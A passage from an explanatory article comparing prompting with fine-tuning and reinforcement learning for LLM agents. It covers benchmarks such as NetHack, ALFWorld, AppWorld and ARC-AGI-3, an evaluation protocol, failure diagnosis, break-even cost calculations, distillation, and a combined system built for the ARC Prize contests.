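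Trained agents did no better. *BALROG* notes that neural networks trained on billions of data points from NetHack had made very limited progress. Researchers also trained networks to imitate autoascend's games and then improved them with RL, which brought them closer to autoascend's performance but didn't match it. One advantage of hand-written rules is that a programmer can encode knowledge from guides and the game's source code directly.

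Some bots have won NetHack, but not always through skilled play. In 2019 a bot called SWAGGINZZZ won in 2,087 turns by predicting the game's random numbers. According to *SWAGGINZZZ*, its creators' account, a person played the first six minutes to find a fountain, and the bot then finished the game in about a minute. The game's maintainers soon closed the loophole. The win is little evidence of how well the bot would have played without predicting the random numbers.

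In November 2026 the software-testing company Antithesis reported a much more consistent result on NetHack. Its system searches through possible ways a program could run, guided by partial descriptions of a strategy. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, report that it finds a winning path on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes, with a median time of under two minutes for the seeds it solves. They describe earlier wins by bots and AI models, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and easier characters.

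The 80% isn't comparable to an ordinary win rate, because the system can explore many continuations of the same game and keep one that wins, while Astra could not undo a move. The figure is closer to pass@k with a very large k than to pass^k. A player who wins one game in a thousand would get at least one win in about 80% of batches of 1,600 games. Antithesis's search is far more efficient than blind repetition, but it still depends on being able to discard failures. That is fine for testing software, but a help-desk agent can't discard failed replies to a customer and keep only the one that works.

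| System | How it chooses actions | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetPlay | Prompted GPT-4 Turbo, hand-written skills | 20 games | Reached level 2.6 on average |
| autoascend | Hand-written rules | 100 games | Reached level 4.0 on average |
| o1-preview in BALROG | Zero-shot prompt | 5 games | 1.57% progress |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompted model, harness of its own | 3 games, stopping at the first win | Won the third |
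| Antithesis | Search over many continuations | Five minutes per seed | Winning path on nearly 80% of seeds |

### A protocol for comparing prompting with training

These systems differ in so many ways that the table can't show whether prompting or training works better. A comparison designed to answer that question should meet seven conditions:

1. **Same base model.** The trained agent should start from the weights that the prompted agent uses.
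2. **Same tasks, harness and step limit.** A change of harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, though the reasoning settings also differed.
3. **Same tuning budget.** Both sides should get the same training tasks, number of rollouts and feedback. Trying out different prompts counts as tuning too.
4. **Untouched test tasks.** The builder should choose prompts and training settings on separate validation tasks, and use the test tasks only once those choices are final.
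5. **Several seeds.** The builder should repeat the training and the prompt search, as well as the test episodes.
6. **Averages instead of best runs.** The report should include every repetition, with a margin of error.
7. **Costs.** The report should give the cost of tuning and the cost of each episode.

The ReAct paper's best-of-six result shows why the sixth condition matters. If six equally good prompts are each scored with a standard error of four points, the best score will be about five points too high on average. The research group Epoch AI used to run models on one of its game benchmarks with two settings for compacting the context and keep the better result. It now uses a fixed setting for most models, but the leaderboard still includes the better of the two results for many older entries.

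Margins of error also depend on the number of tasks. For n different tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of a success rate p is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). On the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, an agent that scores 90% has a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about five points. More attempts at the same games reduce the noise from individual episodes but can't show how the agent would do on different games.

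Comparing two agents task by task often shows more clearly whether one is better than comparing their total scores. Suppose a prompted agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and a trained one solves 68. If the trained agent solves everything the prompted one does plus eight more, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the trained agent solves 24 tasks that the prompted one fails, but fails 16 that the prompted one solves, the same eight-point lead could easily be luck.

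Repeated attempts cost money, which may explain why many papers report so few. In 2024, one attempt at a tau-bench retail task cost about $0.61, including $0.23 for the simulated customer. Eight attempts at all 115 tasks would have cost about $560. That is much less than most training runs cost, but testing dozens of prompts this way is expensive.

### Applying the protocol to AppWorld

The 2025 AppWorld study by Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues meets several of these conditions. The prompted and trained agents had the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the tests included some applications absent from training. RL with LOOP raised success on the normal tests by 32 points, far too large a gain to come from noise in the test episodes.

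The two agents received very unequal amounts of tuning. The trained model practiced repeatedly on 72 tasks, while nobody had optimized the other agent's prompt on them. GEPA-Curator's large gains on AppWorld suggest that optimizing the prompt matters a great deal, though those gains came from a different model, and a stronger model rewrote its prompt.

The study's ranges also come from a single trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training seeds. But *ProCredit* found large gains from RL on AppWorld over several training runs, which makes it unlikely that LOOP's improvement is due to one lucky run.

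The study shows that RL made this model much better than it was with an ordinary prompt, but not that RL beats prompting when both get the same effort. To test that, researchers could run a prompt optimizer such as GEPA on the untrained Qwen model, with the same 72 tasks and as many rollouts as LOOP used. They would repeat both methods several times, then run each resulting agent eight times on every test task and report pass^8 alongside the average.

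## Choosing between prompting and training, or combining them

A fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning requires two finished agents, but most builders have to choose when they have only a prompted agent that fails too often and some recorded episodes. Those episodes are the best evidence for deciding what to do next.

### Finding out why the agent fails

The builder should first run the failed tasks again, several times, without changing anything. If an agent solves a task half the time, about half of its failures will disappear on the next attempt, so a useless edit to the prompt can look like a cure. A task that sometimes succeeds is a sign of inconsistency. If a task fails every time, something is missing, and the builder can look for it in this order:

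1. Play a few of the tasks by hand through the harness, seeing only what the model sees and using only its commands. If a person gets stuck too, or if the environment rejects many of the agent's commands, the interface needs fixing.
2. Add the fact that the agent seems to lack, such as the right verb for washing. If the agent now succeeds, that fact belongs in the prompt or in a tool description.
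3. Restate an earlier observation just before the step where the agent went wrong. If this helps, the agent had lost track of the state, and the harness should keep more history or better notes.
4. If the agent still fails with a workable interface, the facts and the history, it probably lacks a skill. Longer reasoning, a stronger model or a program that handles the difficult part may supply it. Otherwise the builder has to train.

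When an agent succeeds at a task only some of the time, the easiest remedy is to retry, if failures are harmless and easy to detect. Otherwise, reinforcement learning is a good candidate, because the agent already produces successful episodes to reinforce.

DSPy's *Tutorial*, for a toolkit that optimizes language-model programs, shows GPT-4o failing a task in ALFWorld. The model had to put a clean bar of soap in a garbage can, but it took the soap from the countertop and put it in the can without washing it. It spent its other 46 actions looking at the can and the soap, except when it once took the soap out and put it back.

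The harness listed the admissible actions at every step and kept the whole trajectory in the context, so the interface and lost state are unlikely causes of the failure. The agent may not have known that soap counts as clean only after a wash at the sink, and adding that rule to the prompt would test this. If the agent still skipped the sink, the more likely problem would be that it didn't reconsider its plan when the episode didn't end. It wrote no thoughts, although it could have done so at any step.

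Problems with the harness can easily be mistaken for a missing skill in the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's basic harness, and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% for the same model in NVIDIA's harness. NVIDIA's harness gave the agent a memory and a 50-line skill file, and required a prediction with every batch of actions. Someone who took 13.3% as the model's limit might have started looking for data to fine-tune it.

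When an agent really does lack a skill, it helps to identify which one, because an agent can be good at one skill and poor at another. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the skills that the benchmark's games require, including testing hypotheses, recovering from wrong assumptions and carrying lessons from one level to the next.

Researchers don't always agree on why agents fail. Two studies from November 2026 examine agents built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, in these games and reach different explanations, though both could be true. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the limit is perception, because the agent receives a picture as a grid of numbers, and this calls for a better interface. *Guessing Without Momentum* finds that the model states the rules but doesn't test them, which is closer to a missing skill.

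*Guessing Without Momentum* also warns that a change to the harness can correct the model's next reply, or make it check more, without helping it complete more levels. Extra descriptions use up context, and exploratory actions lower the score. A builder should therefore judge a change by how many tasks the agent completes, even if its trajectories look more sensible.

### What training requires

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, or to a service that will fine-tune a closed model. It also requires either good trajectories or a reward that the agent can't earn by cheating. The environment has to stay stable long enough for the trained behavior to be useful, and the agent has to run often enough to justify the cost of training. As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues suggest prompting while exploring a new task and fine-tuning once the task is known, a good method exists and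 data is plentiful.

Whether a builder has enough data to justify fine-tuning depends partly on how else the data could be used. In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, fine-tuning on 162 HotpotQA trajectories did worse than a ReAct prompt, and fine-tuning on 512 did slightly better, at 33.8% to 32.0%. But an agent without any fine-tuning scored 38.2% after the researchers used 500 questions to calibrate how uncertain the model had to be before it searched. On a set of yes/no questions, fine-tuning on 283 trajectories was enough to beat the ReAct prompt, by 60.7% to 55.5%, though the calibrated agent still scored highest.

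RL needs some successes to start from, and an average success rate can hide types of task that have almost none. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) used GRPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, and overall success rose from 7% to 28%. On cleaning chores, however, success fell from less than 1% to zero. On cooling chores it rose from 1.5% to 34%, so the outcome is hard to predict when the starting rate is this low. A builder should check the starting success rate for each type of task.

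### Working out the break-even

Let F be the full cost of training, including the trajectories, the checker, failed runs and final tests. Let c_p be the cost of an episode with the prompted agent and c_t the cost with the trained one, including hosting. Training pays for itself after

N = F / (c_p − c_t)

episodes. If c_t is not lower than c_p, it never does, and only better results can justify it.

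FireAct, from 2023, provides a small historical example. With GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues cut the time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7 and the cost from $0.0026 to $0.0022. OpenAI charged eight times as much for a fine-tuned model, but the agent no longer had to resend worked examples at every step. A training run cost about $10, so the break-even comes at

10 / (0.0026 − 0.0022) = 25,000 questions,

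leaving out the GPT-4 trajectories and the researchers' time. The fine-tuned model also answered more questions correctly. Dividing cost by accuracy gives 0.83 cents per correct answer before training and 0.56 cents after. If only correct answers have any value, the break-even falls to about 9,600 questions.

Dropping the examples from the prompt saves less today because a harness that only adds text to the end of the context can cache the processed form of everything before it. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 98.4% of 1.78 billion prompt tokens came from the cache. Reading prompts took 1.3% of the busy time, while writing output took 50.1%.

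In *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), Paper Instruments reports using RL to train an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, for office work in fields such as finance and law. In its own tests, the trained model cost $0.13 per task. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $2.09. Two other models beat it by three points at most: Claude Opus 5.5, at $6.96 per task, and GPT-6 Sol, at $1.26. The competitors all ran at maximum reasoning, which raises their cost.

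Most of that saving comes from choosing a cheap base model. Training raised GLM's scores by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks and cut the tokens it generated by 6.5%. If cost is proportional to tokens generated, the untrained model would have cost about $0.14 per task. The table shows the break-even point for a hypothetical training cost of $50,000.

| Prompted alternative | Cost per task | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
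|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.96 | $6.83 | 7,300 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.26 | $1.13 | 44,000 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, untrained | about $0.14 | about $0.009 | 5.5 million |

Builders should compare a trained agent with the cheapest prompted agent that does the job well enough. If untrained GLM is good enough, training it saves almost nothing. If it falls just short, spending the $50,000 on training adds about four points, and the builder has to decide whether that gain is worth the money.

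A different harness may also reduce costs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents that scored 99.0%, 99.9% and 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $400, $654 and $2,986. The agent that scored 100% cost more than seven times as much as the one that scored 99.0%, though the agents may not all use the same model.

The calculation also assumes that the trained agent stays in use until it breaks even, but a newer model may arrive first. Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a week and compares its trained agent with GPT-6 Sol. It needs 44 weeks to recover $50,000. If it switches to a better model after 20 weeks, it has recovered $22,600 and loses the other $27,400. If it keeps its agent but an equally good prompted model appears at that point for $0.50 per task, the saving drops to $0.37 per task, and recovering the remaining $27,400 takes another 74 weeks.

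If the trained agent will last T weeks at v tasks a week, training pays only when

v · T · (c_p − c_t) > F.

If the fine-tuned model is used for 20 weeks, the company would need more than 2,200 tasks a week. Retraining on a newer base model should cost less than the first round because the tasks and the checker can be reused. A builder who expects to change models often should spend more of the budget on the tasks and the checker.

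### Using one method to help the other

Training a smaller model on a prompted agent's successful episodes, as FireAct did, is a form of distillation, with the prompted agent as the teacher. DSPy's tutorial, with runs from December 2024, does this in ALFWorld as follows:

1. An optimizer improves GPT-4o's prompt using 200 training games, adding at most one worked example.
2. GPT-4o plays the training games with that prompt.
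3. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, is the student. It starts with the same prompt, and fine-tuning makes it imitate GPT-4o's successful episodes.

On 200 other games, GPT-4o-mini rose from 15.0% to 71.5%, while GPT-4o scored 57.5% before its prompt was optimized. The student can outperform its teacher because it trains only on successful episodes. But the DSPy tutorial gives no score for GPT-4o with the optimized prompt, so the student may not have beaten the teacher it learned from. It also gives no score for GPT-4o-mini with that prompt but no training, so it is unclear how much of the gain needed training.

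A fine-tuned model can also learn from its teacher how to recover from errors. When Chen and colleagues made the search tool return nothing half the time, prompted GPT-3.5 fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, and the fine-tuned version fell from 39.2% to 33.6%. When the tool returned random results instead of empty ones, the fine-tuned model lost only two points and the prompted one nearly nine. The fine-tuned model probably held up better because the GPT-4 trajectories it was trained on already contained useless searches followed by better ones. Lv and colleagues' fine-tuned agent, which had seen only tool calls that worked, handled unexpected replies badly. Successful trajectories that include a mistake and a recovery are therefore worth keeping in the training data.

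*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent distillation" for transfer into artifacts and harnesses as well as models, so the lessons don't have to be stored in the weights. By that definition, using a stronger model to rewrite a prompt for a weaker one is also distillation.

Training can also come before prompting. The agent is first trained in habits that stay useful, such as reading the documentation before calling a tool, and the prompt then gives it the details that change, such as prices, tool names and a customer's rules. This works only if the trained agent still uses its prompt, which is another reason to vary such details during training.

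Finally, a builder can alternate between prompting and training. A better prompt produces more successful episodes, training on those episodes changes the model, and the changed model may need a different prompt. Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has extra help in its context, and the student learns to act the same way without it.

Adding steps doesn't always improve the agent, though. *More Methods, Better Agents?* compares several such methods on ALFWorld with the same 2-billion-parameter model. Skill-SD reached 74%, compared with 28% for GRPO alone, and solved 86% of the cleaning chores that GRPO never learned. But adding a different form of self-distillation to GRPO lowered its score to 22%, and another method, SDAR, reached only 14%. After each step, the builder should test the agent on the same validation tasks and return to the previous version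 if the score has dropped.

### A system that combines them

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines notes, distillation and RL. Frieder built it for the ARC Prize 2026 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. ARC-AGI-2 consists of non-interactive grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of the games already described. Entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a model such as GPT-6 Astra. Frieder ran the 176-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four small graphics cards for twelve hours in one contest and on a single larger card for nine hours in the other.

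On the public leaderboards, the best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. In the final results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, the winning scores were 91.25% and 72.56%. These scores come from the private test sets, so they don't show how Frieder's entries ranked. The hardware contrasts with the expense of running a large prompted model. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%, though on a different set of games.

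Frieder's scores are for complete systems and can't be divided among their components. Still, each component's function limits what it could have contributed.

The notes hold everything the agent learns about a particular game. The agent tests ideas about the rules with short batches of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that outlast the context. Frieder trained no weights on the test games and gave the agent no learned exploration policy. Once a context window is full, the agent can carry a rule from level 1 to level 5 only through these files. Good notes are not enough to make a good agent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that its first attempts at the same contest, using open weights in a harness adapted from another project, scored between 0.00 and 0.27, and that the agent kept resetting the games.

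Distillation helps fit the model onto the hardware here, which was not its purpose in DSPy's tutorial. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 176 billion weights take up about 352 gigabytes, and either set of cards has 96. Frieder removed some of the model's experts, the sub-networks that each handle part of the input, and stored the rest at about three bits per weight. Even with every expert kept, three bits per weight would reduce the total to about 66 gigabytes. Such heavy rounding damages a model, so quantization-aware distillation trains the compressed version to imitate the original. This mainly restores lost ability rather than adding any, but a model of this size could not have been entered without compression.

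RL's contribution is the least certain. Only one selected entry in each contest used RL-trained weights. On ARC-AGI-2 the system loaded them at the start, but on ARC-AGI-3 it switched to them after six hours, so they could affect only the last third of a nine-hour run. Measuring their effect would require running the same system several times both with and without them. Frieder concludes that the result comes from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

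The system's recorder is also easy to copy. While the agent plays, it saves the exact tokens and the probability the model gave to each one. RL on old episodes needs those probabilities to calculate each update. If the model's provider makes them available, a builder can record them while the agent is still only prompted, and won't have to collect the data again if they later decide to train it.

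### A decision table

| What the builder finds | What to try first | When to train |
|---|---|---|
| A person gets stuck in the harness too | Fix the observations, commands or parser | Only after the interface works |
| One added fact cures the failure | Put the fact in the prompt | If there are many such facts and they rarely change |
| Restating an observation cures the failure | Keep more history or better notes | Rarely |
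| The same task sometimes succeeds | Retry, if failures are harmless and easy to detect | If there is a trustworthy reward for RL |
| The task always fails, even with the facts and history | Allow more reasoning or use a stronger model | If a stronger agent can supply successful episodes |
| The agent works but costs too much | Try a cheaper model or harness | If use will pass the break-even before a better model arrives |
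| Tools or rules change often | Keep the details in the prompt | Only for habits that will outlast the changes |
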